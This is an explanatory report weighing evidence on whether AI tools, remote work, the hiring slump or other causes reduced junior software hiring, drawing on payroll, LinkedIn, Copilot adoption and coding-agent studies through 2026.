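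The timing of the tax change fits the fall in software hiring, but Frank and colleagues present the link as a hypothesis and know of no peer-reviewed estimate of the change's effect on jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the payroll gap for young workers in AI-exposed jobs also exists outside technology, but that is weak evidence about developers. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in 2025, which may provide a better test. The gap has widened since then, from 15% to 19%, although such a broad figure could hide a recovery at small software firms.

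### Fewer hires, more graduates

The whole US labour market has slowed down. The hires rate is the number of people hired in a month as a share of everyone employed. Averaged over twelve months, it fell from 4.4% in spring 2022 to 3.3% in March 2026, about where it stood in 2013 and 2014, according to EPI. Fewer people are leaving their jobs too, mainly because fewer are quitting. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo Global Management blames this "low-hire, low-fire" market for beginners' difficulties, according to Fortune (2026).

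EPI adds that hiring has fallen less in the industries where young graduates tend to work than in those that employ mostly people without degrees, and concludes that AI is unlikely to be the cause. But industry figures can't show what happened to particular occupations. Education and health services employ more young graduates than any other sector and have grown by 15.9% since 2019, but that growth does little to help people looking for a first programming job. A slowdown that hit everyone equally would also have hurt young people in warehouses and hospitals, yet the payroll data show that employment of young people in occupations less exposed to AI grew by about 10%.

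The Associated Press reported that the number of computing graduates had tripled in a decade, so each graduate would face far more competition even if firms hired as many beginners as before. This partly explains why computing majors have high unemployment and why graduates send out hundreds of applications. But if nothing else had changed, more graduates should have meant at least as many young developers in work, at lower pay. Instead, firms employ fewer young developers, and for a while their base pay grew faster than that of older developers.

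Students have started to react, and enrolment in computing fell at many US universities in autumn 2025 after years of growth. Because a degree takes about four years, graduating classes will probably stay large until near the end of the decade.

### Remote work

Remote work is the rival explanation with the strongest evidence. New York Fed economists argue in Liberty Street Economics that it makes beginners harder to train, and estimate that it explains 64% of the rise in unemployment among young graduates between 2017–2019 and 2022–2024. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), unemployment in jobs that can be done remotely rose by about one percentage point among young graduates and fell slightly among workers aged 29 and over. There was little difference between young and older graduates in jobs that must be done in person.

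Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, set out why this might happen in a small model of what a junior employee is worth to a firm:

V = (y − w + λS) / (r + λ + δ)

Here y is what the junior produces in a year, minus the cost of the senior time spent on supervision, and w is the junior's wage. S is a senior employee's value to the firm, λ is the yearly rate at which juniors become seniors, r is the interest rate, and δ is the rate at which juniors leave. Remote work lowers y by making supervision more expensive, and lowers λ by slowing learning.

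If a junior's output just covers the wage, S is $100,000, and λ, r and δ are 0.25, 0.05 and 0.20, the junior is worth $50,000 to the firm. If remote work takes an extra $5,000 of senior time a year and reduces λ to 0.20, that value falls to about $33,000, even though AI plays no part. A higher interest rate, r, also lowers the value.

Lambert and Schindler cite a study by the same New York Fed economist and two colleagues, in which sitting near teammates increased the feedback software engineers received by 18.3%. It also improved code quality, and younger engineers gained the most.

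Lambert and Schindler tested the idea on 243 million new hires, taken mostly from LinkedIn profiles, and 407 million job postings in the United States, the UK, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. In all four countries, the share of new hires going to juniors ended up 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level. The researchers then scored each occupation on AI exposure and on remote work. They based the remote work score on how many of the occupation's job postings in 2021 and 2022 offered at least one remote day a week.

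The two scores rank occupations in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.77 on a scale where 1 means an identical order. Software developers are near the top of both rankings and electricians near the bottom. When two possible causes overlap this much, a study of only one can easily attribute the other's effect to it.

A hypothetical example shows how an effect of remote work can be mistaken for an effect of AI. Of 20 occupations, ten are exposed to AI. Eight of the exposed occupations have gone remote, as have two of the unexposed ones. Remote work cuts the junior share of hires by 10 points wherever it is adopted, and AI has no effect. The junior share then falls by an average of 8 points in the exposed occupations and 2 points in the others, so a researcher who looks only at AI exposure finds an effect of 6 points. The error shows up only when the researcher compares remote occupations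 with each other and finds the same 10-point fall with and without exposure. The two effects can be separated only because four occupations are either exposed but not remote, or remote but not exposed.

Lambert and Schindler made this comparison with real data. When they tested each score separately, a large difference in either one (two standard deviations) predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of hires by 2025. When they included both, the effect of remote work remained and most of the AI effect disappeared. The table gives the average change in the junior share of hires for 2023 to 2025, in percentage points, for a score one standard deviation higher.

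| Units compared | Remote work alone | Remote work, allowing for AI | AI alone | AI, allowing for remote work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occupations within states | −1.69 | −1.42 | −1.34 | −0.41 |
| Occupation groups within firms | −1.88 | −1.57 | −1.59 | −0.45 |

By 2025, about one in 20 financial analyst hires had shifted from a junior to a more experienced worker, relative to hires of construction carpenters. The remote-work effect remained when the researchers left out any one group of occupations, including computing. They also compared firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 with similar firms that had not. The junior share of hires and the share of postings asking for three years of experience or less each fell about one percentage point more at the firms offering remote work. The researchers had no equivalent measure of which firms had adopted AI.

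That last gap also affects the main comparison. The remote-work score records what employers offered, while the AI score rates what the technology could do, so the comparison may attribute too much of the decline to remote work because it is better measured. Lambert and Schindler simulated random errors in the AI score and found that they would rarely produce such a result. But the difference between what AI could do and what firms used it for is unlikely to be random. Lambert and Schindler say that their results don't rule out large effects of AI on the labour market, and their data end in 2025, when coding agents were only starting to spread.

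### What happens to the payroll results

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's test on the ADP payroll data and found the opposite. One standard deviation more AI exposure was associated with a 1.06-point fall in the junior share of hires between 2019 and 2025. When they controlled for remote work, the fall grew to 1.52 points, while the remote-work effect did not hold up.

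*The Broken Ladder* defines juniors by job title and work history, while the payroll study defines them by age. The payroll study also covers only the United States, unlike *The Broken Ladder*. In the payroll rerun, the junior share in exposed jobs was 0.59 points lower in 2018, long before ChatGPT, than in 2019. It was about the same in 2022 as in 2018. If 2019 was an unusually good year for young people in exposed jobs, some of the later fall is an artefact of measuring from that year.

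It is unclear which of the two studies is right about programmers, because programmers score high on both measures and neither study can separate the causes within that one occupation.

The Stanford economists also tested the rival explanations against their main result. The next table shows how many percentage points more slowly employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew from November 2022 to June 2026 in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

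| Controlling for | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Interest-rate sensitivity | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Controlling for interest rates and remote work changes the gap little, but controlling for education cuts it by half or more. With all three controls, the estimate is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero in either group of firms.

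Controlling for education may shrink the gap because something other than AI hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic or a general surplus of graduates. In that case, the simple gap includes harm that AI didn't cause, and the smaller figure is closer to the truth. But AI may hurt graduates precisely because it replaces the kind of knowledge that degrees teach. Controlling for education would then remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure, just as comparing only days with equally wet roads would hide part of rain's effect on accidents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as a range. Their data can't show which explanation is right, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, which leaves few comparable jobs at the two ends of the exposure scale.

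The gap between 2022 and 2024 was also much larger in the payroll data, at 13.2 points, than in the American Community Survey, where it was 2.2 points with a margin of error that includes zero. Restricting the survey to full-time employees, as in the payroll data, hardly changes its figure. The two sources differ most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows employment of young workers growing faster in exposed jobs than in unexposed ones. The Census Bureau's new way of weighting the 2024 answers accounts for some of the difference, and without weights the survey gap widens to 4.7 points.

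In professional, information and financial services, the gap is nearly the same in both sources, at 23.1 points in the ADP payroll data and 21.3 in the survey. Those industries have 34% of the young workers in the payroll data but only 22% in the survey, which helps explain why ADP's overall gap is larger. The national effect is therefore probably smaller than the overall payroll figure, but the decline in the industries that hire many programmers seems real.

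### Remote work first, then AI

In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming argues that remote work and then AI hurt junior workers, so the two shouldn't be treated as competing explanations. Remote work made juniors harder to train and let firms recruit experienced people from far away instead. Over 12% of new hires now live more than 50 miles from work, whereas less than 4% of all workers did in 2019.

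Remote work also forced firms to put office routines into tickets, shared documents and message threads. Deming compares this to the shipping container, which standardised cargo so that machines could move it. An AI system can take on a task much more easily when both the request and the result are written down. He cites research showing that firms that adopted remote-work technology during the pandemic were later more likely to invest in AI.

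If he is right, controlling for remote work may hide some of AI's effect, because remote work is part of how AI reached junior jobs. But the argument fits accountants or analysts better than programmers. Software teams were using bug trackers and written code review long before 2020, so the pandemic standardised less of their work. The loss of teaching probably mattered more for them. Deming notes that in the study of engineers' seating, senior engineers wrote more code when they worked from home because they spent less time helping juniors.

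He also doubts that AI first became important in November 2022, since only 5.4% of US firms had adopted it by early 2024. He thinks it is better to look for effects from May 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code.

### Layoffs blamed on AI

Company announcements are a poor guide to what AI has done, though Deming notes that 40% of layoff narratives cited AI in May 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) looked into several well-known cases in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. The payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026 and credited AI, but it had more than tripled its workforce during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Snap cut about 1,000 jobs in April after an activist investor had demanded savings. When Intuit cut 3,000 in May, the press linked the layoffs to its new deals with AI companies, but its chief executive said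 that "none of it had to do with AI".

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have long argued that AI will change work slowly, and surveys support them. In one, 59% of US hiring managers said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it is received better than financial trouble. Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies to tick a box on mass-layoff notices if AI was involved. By late May 2026 only one company had done so, for 46 of roughly 25,000 workers. The true number is probably higher, because companies have little reason to tick the box.

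Most of the harm to beginners came through hiring rather than layoffs. Employers' expectations of AI may matter more than their use of it. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, while 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had introduced. A firm that stops recruiting graduates because it expects AI to do their work has reduced junior hiring on account of AI, even if the tools never do that work. But employers don't always act on such beliefs. Frank and colleagues describe an experiment in which employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities came to think it could automate more office work, yet did not change their hiring plans to match. They expected higher productivity, new kinds of jobs and more spending on training.

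## Junior hiring at firms that adopted a coding assistant

Most of the evidence on either side of the argument compares occupations, and more of it is unlikely to settle the matter. Exposure scores don't measure which firms use AI, and exposed occupations also had more remote work and more graduates, so the 19% gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among young workers has several possible causes. To separate them, researchers need to know which firms started using AI, and when. In *AI and Labor Markets*, Chandar (2025) listed better data on firms' adoption among the things economists still lacked.

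Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, followed 5,414 private companies from January 2021 to June 2025. The companies have their headquarters in the Americas or Europe, mostly in the United States, and employ about 38% of the US programming workforce. Licence records from GitHub, which sells the coding assistant Copilot, gave the month in which each company bought it. The hiring figures came from Revelio Labs, which builds work histories largely from LinkedIn profiles.

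### How adopting firms differed from the start

Companies that bought Copilot already differed from those that did not before its business version went on sale in January 2023, which complicates comparing the two groups in these records. In September 2022, the buyers had 10,754 employees on average, compared with 4,218 at the other companies, and their workforce had grown by 10.5% in a year, compared with 5.4%. Their technical hiring had also risen more in the 2021 boom and fallen faster in 2022.

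Raymond and Dillon ran the simple comparison anyway. After ChatGPT's release, technical hiring at the buyers fell by about 10% relative to the other companies, yet their technical headcount ended up nearly 7% higher. The first figure could be used to claim that AI destroys jobs and the second that it creates them. Neither is strong evidence of Copilot's effect, because the buyers had recruited heavily in the boom, then slowed hiring and kept the people they had.

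### Review dates fixed before Copilot existed

The researchers needed something that made some companies adopt earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans, and they used the timing of the companies' contract meetings with GitHub. All the companies in the sample already paid for GitHub Enterprise, a non-AI platform where programmers store code and review each other's changes. About once a year, each company's purchasing staff meet GitHub's sales representatives to adjust the number of licences and look at new features.

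A developer at a large company can't install Copilot until lawyers have read the contract, security staff have checked what happens to the company's code, and someone has found the money. At a scheduled review these people are already meeting about GitHub, so adding Copilot takes much less effort than starting a separate purchase. Raymond and Dillon used the review dates GitHub had on record in December 2022, a month before Copilot's business launch. A company due for review in February 2023 had an easy chance to buy Copilot months before one due in October, although neither had chosen its date with Copilot in mind.

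Companies with early and late reviews had similar hiring rates, industries and staff make-up. They differed in size, because GitHub's sales teams earn more commission on big contracts and had tended to sign the largest customers early in the year. Letting large and small companies follow different hiring trends hardly changes the estimates. Companies also don't seem to have rushed to buy before their review or waited for it. About 4% of those without Copilot bought it each month until the month of their review, when the rate jumped.

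### From the review to the effect of Copilot

Four quarters after a review, it had raised the chance that a company had adopted Copilot by 21.5 percentage points. The calculation starts with this effect, which economists call the first stage. Some companies would have bought Copilot without the review, and others still hadn't bought it by then.

The reduced-form estimate is the effect of a review on hiring at all reviewed companies, whether or not they bought Copilot. Their technical hiring was about 7% lower (0.073 log points). This covers eight kinds of job, including software engineers, data engineers and cybersecurity staff.

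The effect of Copilot itself is the ratio of the two:

−0.073 ÷ 0.215 = −0.340

If 1,000 companies reach their review, about 215 of them end up with Copilot because of it. The review should make no difference to the other 785, which either have Copilot anyway or still lack it. If average hiring across all 1,000 falls by 0.073 log points, the 215 must therefore account for the whole fall, with an average drop of 0.340 log points. That is 29% fewer technical hires a quarter (e to the power −0.340 is 0.71). The paper's monthly version of the calculation, in which hiring falls by 7.6% and adoption rises by 19.3 percentage points, gives a 34% drop.

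This analysis assumes that a review affects hiring only through Copilot. If companies also set their recruitment budgets around that date, the ratio would mix the effect of those budgets with Copilot's. Raymond and Dillon tested for this and found that hiring of accountants did not fall after reviews, which counts against a general hiring freeze. They also moved every review date back a year, before Copilot was available to businesses, and found no significant effect on hiring.

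The test with earlier, pretend review dates is weaker than it looks because its data stop at the end of 2022, two quarters after the pretend reviews, while the real decline appears mostly in the third and fourth quarters. After two quarters, technical hiring was down by 0.033 log points following the pretend reviews and 0.050 following the real ones, a small difference. Hiring of junior software engineers did not fall after the pretend reviews, so the result that matters most to beginners is better supported.

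### Which jobs lost hires

Raymond and Dillon used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to estimate how much of each technical job consisted of writing, testing, explaining or debugging code. The estimates are based on descriptions that people wrote on LinkedIn of jobs they started between 2018 and 2022. Software engineers had the highest share, at 47%, followed by application developers, data engineers and quality assurance engineers. Raymond and Dillon call these four roles code-intensive. The share was lower in infrastructure (19%), cybersecurity (15%), systems (7%) and design engineering (5%), which is mostly hardware and product design.

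Hiring fell for juniors in code-intensive jobs, but not evenly for all juniors. It also didn't fall most in the jobs with the most coding, so overlap with Copilot's abilities wasn't all that mattered. The table shows the calculation for each group four quarters after a review, with the 95% confidence interval in the last column.

| New hires | Rise in adoption (points) | Effect of review on hiring (log points) | Ratio | Effect of adopting Copilot | Range |
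| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All technical jobs | 21.5 | −0.073 | −0.340 | −29% | −61% to +9% |
| Junior software engineers | 21.1 | −0.108 | −0.513 | −40% | −72% to +1% |
| Experienced software engineers | 21.1 | −0.034 | −0.160 | −15% | −56% to +64% |
| Systems and infrastructure engineers | 23.8 | +0.050 | +0.212 | +24% | −22% to +122% |

The ranges are very wide and all include zero, though the one for junior software engineers only barely does. Dividing by a first stage of about a fifth enlarges both the estimate and its uncertainty, so the undivided figure is safer to rely on. Reviewed companies hired about 10% fewer junior software engineers than companies still waiting for their review, a statistically significant difference. The 40% is a best guess at what happened inside the companies that adopted Copilot because of the review.

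The finding of no fall in hiring for experienced engineers is also uncertain, since the data are compatible with a drop of 15% or even 50%. The evidence that juniors fared worse than seniors is stronger when it draws on all eight roles. In the four code-intensive roles, a review lowered the number of juniors hired per experienced hire by about 15% relative to the other four, and this estimate is statistically significant.

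Revelio's "junior" category covers interns, trainees and early-career staff. The average junior software engineer in the sample had finished a bachelor's degree 4.8 years before starting the job, so the 40% fall is not specific to people straight out of college. The juniors that companies hired had about the same degrees and experience as before, which suggests that companies hired fewer of them without becoming much choosier.

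Code-intensive roles made up 72% of junior technical hires before Copilot's launch and 52% with Copilot. The paper's estimates imply that, for every 100 juniors hired before, the 72 in code-intensive roles fall to about 44 and the 28 in other roles rise to about 40. The rise is much less certain than the fall, because hiring of systems and infrastructure engineers did not increase by a statistically significant amount. If the other roles had stayed at 28, the code-intensive share would have fallen only to about 61%. A graduate might still reasonably conclude that infrastructure or security work was a less crowded way into the field, but not that these jobs were becoming more numerous.

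### How companies made the cut

Companies hired fewer people but don't appear to have dismissed more. A year after a review, the rate at which technical staff left or lost their jobs was 2.9% higher, well within the margin of error, and Raymond and Dillon can rule out a rise of more than about 12% at the average reviewed company. Companies also advertised about 14% fewer technical jobs, while each advertisement stayed up for about as long as before. If they had been struggling to find people with rare AI skills, the advertisements should have stayed up longer.

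Total technical headcount hardly moved because companies hire few people relative to their existing staff. The average company in the sample employed 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month. A 7.6% cut in hiring means between one and two fewer hires a month, or 16 over a year, which is about 2% of the technical staff. Current employees could easily miss this change, but it is much bigger for applicants.

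Companies kept hiring experienced software engineers in similar numbers but seem to have chosen different ones. For new senior engineers, the time since their bachelor's degree was 1.3 years longer than before, and the share with a master's or doctorate was 4.7 percentage points higher. External hiring of senior engineers fell by about 13%, while internal moves into senior posts did not fall.

These figures are averages over all reviewed companies, but only about a fifth of them adopted Copilot because of the review. If that fifth accounts for the whole change, its new senior hires had over six years more experience than the usual 8.7 years, which is hard to believe. LinkedIn profiles also omit the degree year for around half of these jobs. Companies probably became choosier about senior engineers, but by less than these figures imply.

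Raymond and Dillon suggest that junior coding jobs suffered most because their tasks are easy to separate from other work. Someone else has usually specified the task and can easily check the result, so an experienced engineer can do it with Copilot instead of passing it on. Senior engineers also write code, but that code depends on design decisions and other teams' needs. In experiments, beginners tend to gain the most speed from AI, but a company whose beginners work faster may need fewer of them. The researchers can't tell whether companies cut back because of what Copilot had done or what managers expected it to do.

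Among the 4,509 companies with staff in India, there was no sign of technical hiring shifting from the home country to India, but the estimates are too rough to rule one out.

### How much of the slump Copilot explains

Between 2022 and 2024, average technical hiring at these companies fell 29%, from 55.3 people a quarter to 39.2. Raymond and Dillon estimated Copilot's share of that drop under three assumptions. Copilot accounts for 10% of the drop if they count only the average effect of a review, 19% if they apply the larger estimate to the companies that adopted because of the review, and 51% if they assume every company that bought Copilot cut hiring as much as those companies did.

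So even the assumption that attributes the most to Copilot leaves about half the slump to other causes. Possible causes include interest rates, the end of the boom, the tax change and AI tools other than Copilot. Copilot's share could be more than half, because companies that bought it without any prompting might have cut hiring by more than the estimate. But even at companies that never bought it, monthly hiring fell from 2.7% of staff in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024. The general slump most likely did more than the coding assistant to keep 2023 graduates from finding programming jobs.

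### What the study leaves out

From 2023 to mid-2025, Copilot completed lines of code and answered questions in a chat window. Coding agents reached most large companies only after the period covered by the data. Agents can do more of a junior's work than Copilot could, and some of a senior's, so Raymond and Dillon think they could deepen the cuts or extend them to more senior jobs. Both researchers also think the cuts could reverse if companies cut too far because they expected too much of AI, or find in a few years that they have nobody to promote.

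The sample consists of big, established employers. The average company is 47 years old and has more than 8,000 staff. Juniors whom these companies turned away may have found work at smaller ones, which the study doesn't follow. Companies with Copilot may also have taken business from competitors, which then hired fewer people. In either case, the estimates can't be scaled up to the whole economy.

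Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and Raymond acknowledges a Microsoft fellowship. The study uses GitHub's own customer records, so outsiders would find it hard to rerun. A finding that Copilot reduces junior hiring is awkward publicity for a company that sells it to young programmers, though it might appeal to finance directors. The paper includes the unflattering ranges along with the headline numbers, which counts in its favour.

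### Studies with other designs

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used résumés and job postings covering tens of millions of workers at about 285,000 US firms. They could not see which firms had bought AI tools, so they counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for what they call a "GenAI integrator", someone hired to build generative AI into the firm's work. Junior employment at adopters fell by 9 to 10% relative to other firms. The fall came from slower hiring rather than from departures or promotions.

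Hosseini and Lichtinger looked at all juniors, not only programmers, so their result applies more broadly than the Copilot study's. But firms choose when to advertise for an AI integrator, which is the weakness the contract reviews were meant to avoid. They deal with this partly by comparing juniors with seniors inside the same firm. This removes anything that affects both groups equally, but not the effect of a boom in junior recruitment that was bound to end. The decline also looks early, since it starts in the first quarter of 2023, when companies had only just begun to buy Copilot, and the contract reviews took about five months to show up in hiring.

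Evidence from Denmark points the other way. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024, covering 11 occupations that chatbots can affect, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Most employers encouraged their staff to use chatbots, and many had built their own. In Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, workers also reported benefits and new tasks. Yet earnings and hours did not change, either for workers who used chatbots or at workplaces that promoted them. The estimates rule out effects larger than 2% after two years, including in early-career jobs.

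That precise result is hard to reconcile with the view that chatbots had already transformed office work by 2024, but it conflicts less with the Copilot finding. Technical workers made up 12.6% of staff at the average company in that sample, so if a company ended up with 8% fewer of them, its total hours would fall by only about 1%. Chatbots are also a broader category than an assistant that a company has installed in its programmers' editors.

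A second Danish study, from the country's central bank, does find a decline. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) identified firms that first used AI in 2023 and compared each with its earlier growth path. Two years later, the adopters had fallen 6% further behind their path than other firms had, and by late 2025 the gap was 11%. Employment in AI-exposed occupations was 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations. Firms again adjusted through hiring rather than layoffs, and wages did not respond.

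Only firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff showed any gap. The Copilot study finds its effect in very large companies, but the two results may still be compatible, because Bonin and colleagues measured total employment, which would not change if a large company replaced a few junior hires with senior ones. Their method also assumes that firms would have kept to their earlier growth path. If Danish adopters, like the buyers of Copilot, had been growing unusually fast in the boom, they would have fallen behind that path even without AI.

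In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) measured what 21,559 US firms spent on AI through the payment company Ramp. The heaviest spenders increased employment by roughly 10% after adopting AI, and their entry-level headcount rose by 12%, while light spenders saw no significant change. Two of the three researchers work at Ramp. The bigger problem is that fast-growing firms have the money for new tools, and the simple comparison in the Copilot data also showed a rise in headcount for that reason. Still, the Ramp sample may well include younger and smaller firms that the Copilot study misses, and some of these could be using AI to grow.

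### Why the results differ

Different methods account for some of the disagreement, but two studies could also both be right and still seem to conflict. Raymond and Dillon use a small piece of accounting that helps to explain how. The number of people a company needs in a given group, such as junior software engineers, is

L = m × T / a

where T is the company's total number of software tasks, m is the share of them that goes to the group, and a is how many tasks one person in the group completes.

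A hypothetical company has 1,000 tasks a quarter. Juniors do 40% of them, at 40 tasks per person, and seniors do 60%, at 60 per person, so the company needs ten of each. After it buys an AI tool, each junior completes 50 tasks and each senior 70, but seniors keep more of the work and the juniors' share drops to 30%. If cheaper software leads the company to take on 1,100 tasks, it needs 6.6 juniors and 11 seniors. If it takes on 1,700, it needs 10.2 juniors and 17 seniors. Junior employment falls by a third in the first case and rises slightly in the second, even though the tool has the same effect on juniors' output and share of tasks in both.

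*How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026), a study of 41 countries, splits the change in hiring after a firm adopts AI into a productivity effect, which is common to the whole firm, and changes in the tasks left to each type of worker. Comparing juniors with seniors in the same firm cancels out the productivity effect and leaves the task changes, so studies that do this tend to find that juniors lose ground relative to seniors. Studies of total employment combine both effects and can find a loss, a gain or no change, depending on how fast the firms were growing.

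Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026) reports that senior employment at companies that adopted AI rose by 6.7% over five years, while junior employment fell by 3%. These firms may have taken on more work without giving juniors enough of it to maintain their employment.

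## What AI now does in junior programming work and what is left to people

The companies that bought Copilot cut junior hiring mainly in code-intensive jobs, before coding agents had spread. As of late 2026, agents can take on whole tasks of the kind senior developers used to give new graduates, though people still do a good deal of the work around those tasks.

### One bug report, from complaint to release

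Suppose a small company sells appointment software to physiotherapy clinics, and a clinic in Phoenix complains that patients have been arriving an hour late since March. This happens because the sign-up page offers a single "Mountain Time" option, which the program treats as Denver time. Most of Arizona doesn't put its clocks forward, so Phoenix matches Denver only in winter, and every reminder email since March has given a time one hour too late.

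Before 2022 this would have been a junior's job, perhaps two days' work, most of it spent learning how the software handles dates. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes how a task like this goes with GitHub's coding agent. A developer writes up the problem and assigns it to the agent, as they would to a colleague. The agent works on a virtual machine in the cloud and puts the result in a draft pull request, a proposed change that waits for review. The developer gets a notification and can merge the change or ask for revisions.

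| Task | Who does it in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Ask the clinic what happened and write up the problem | A person |
| Find the code that converts the times | An agent |
| Write a test that fails because of the bug, then fix the code | An agent |
| Decide what to do about existing clinics and reminders already in the queue | A person |
| Correct the stored data | An agent, under supervision |
| Review the change | An agent for a first pass, then a person who approves it |
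| Release the new version and watch for trouble | An agent, under supervision |
| Tell the clinics and answer for the mistake | A person |

This division is a judgement, and a company that trusts its agents more would hand over some of the supervised tasks. The decision about existing clinics is the most likely to go wrong. Some receptionists in Arizona noticed the problem months ago and have been entering appointments an hour early to make up for it. An automatic correction would make their patients arrive an hour too soon. Nothing in the code shows this habit, but the person who answers the clinics' calls may well know about it.

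A junior would once have done the two tasks that the agent now does alone, and would probably have written the data correction too. Most of the remaining work requires knowledge of the clinics or the authority to approve a change, and a new graduate has neither in the first week.

### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor call this pattern a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Deciding covers framing the problem, specifying what to build and planning. Executing covers design and implementation. Delivering covers testing, verification, integration and maintenance. These are kinds of work rather than stages, and a developer may switch between them many times in a day. They argue that AI has reduced the work of executing but left deciding and delivering largely unchanged.

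One argument is that writing code was never the main constraint on developers' output. A 2019 paper cited for this view summarised earlier studies in which developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding. If a developer spends 30% of the week writing code and an agent takes over all of it, the developer can do at most about 43% more work (1 ÷ 0.7), however fast the agent is.

In their view, deciding is hard to automate because it requires thinking about users, the market, the organisation's priorities and sometimes regulation. They accept that AI will make more of these decisions over time. But once any company can use AI to make a decision, making it well no longer sets a company apart, so people move on to harder decisions. They expect this to continue indefinitely because software keeps growing more complex.

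Narayanan and Kapoor's case for delivery is partly about today's agents, which they consider too unreliable for a team to ship critical code without testing and understanding it. The rest of their case does not depend on how good agents become. Someone has to be accountable when software fails, and they think law, liability and professional norms can keep that responsibility with people. Both outer layers also require a deep understanding of the code and the business, which takes time to build.

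The argument is about total demand for software engineers, and it is much less comforting for beginners, whose work was mostly execution. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the occupation classified as programming in US statistics, which is roughly all execution, was already shrinking and paid much less than software engineering long before ChatGPT.

The boundaries are also less firm than in the image. Testing and integration belong to the delivery layer, yet in the Phoenix example the agent runs the tests and prepares the change for merging. Responsibility seems more likely to stay with people than delivery as a whole.

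### How much of the extra code reaches users

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is a study by Demirer and colleagues of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. The researchers combined public activity with Microsoft's internal records of who used which AI tool. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because by 2025 many apparent non-users were using AI privately. The table shows the change in each developer's output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a version published for others to use.

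| Tools adopted | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autocomplete | +228% | +36% | +11% | +10% |
| Agents that work alongside the developer | +741% | +109% | +65% | +20% |
| Both of these plus agents that work alone | about +1,630% | +180% | about +150% | +30% |

Narayanan and Kapoor report eight times the code and 30% more releases, but those figures come from two different rows. With agents that work alongside the developer, code rose eightfold and releases rose by 20%. The 30% rise in releases goes with about 17 times the code. Matching the figures correctly widens the gap between code and releases, so the mistake doesn't weaken their argument.

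Developers may take up new tools when they are about to be busy, which would inflate the estimates. Demirer and colleagues checked this with two tools that involve no AI. Taking up a paid GitHub plan had no lasting effect on commits, but commits rose by a lasting 23% or so after developers took up Docker, which packages software so that it runs anywhere. Busy developers may therefore account for some of the 109%, but probably not most of it.

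The researchers explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as review. If the earlier stage produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage rises by a factor of

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how heavily the next stage depends on the earlier one, and σ measures how easily extra input from the earlier stage can replace human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. With θ set to 0.5 for illustration, eight times as much code raises the next stage's output by about 26%. Unlimited code raises it by about the same amount, because reviewers then limit output.

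The formula holds human effort fixed, though the researchers acknowledge that real developers would adjust. People who no longer write code can review more of it, which loosens the limit. A release counts once whether it contains five improvements or fifty, so the number of releases may understate what reached users. The estimate for releases also excludes most developers in the sample, because they had published none beforehand. The data end in December 2025, just after the effect of Claude Code on commits jumped with the arrival of a stronger model, Opus 4.5.

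*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions with AI agents from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the study's first version, from April 2026, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite, only 44% of the code that agents wrote survived into the developers' commits. In the September version, 59% did. Agents probably got better in between, but the sample also grew from 205 projects to 707 and drew less heavily on Claude Code, so the rise alone does not show how much agents improved.

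Before committing, developers deleted about 30% of the code the agents wrote. The researchers checked 100 of these deletions by hand and found that in 92 of them the code had not reappeared in any form. The true survival rate is likely lower than 59%, because a developer who abandons a session leaves no log.

The sessions also show some of what supervision involves. Developers interrupted Claude Code or pushed back on its work after half of their prompts, while the agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns. Many interruptions came when the agent had finished its plan and was about to start coding. The most common specific request was for help understanding existing code, ahead of writing new code.

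Even so, people may be supervising agents less. Agents wrote nearly all the committed code in fewer than 20% of sessions in February 2026 and in more than half in recent months. Such commits introduced 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 lines, nearly four times the 0.12 in commits written entirely by people. This is down from the ninefold difference that Narayanan and Kapoor quote from the April version. Baumann and colleagues counted the flaws with an automatic scanner, and their volunteers are early adopters working on open-source projects, so a bank's developers might well behave differently.

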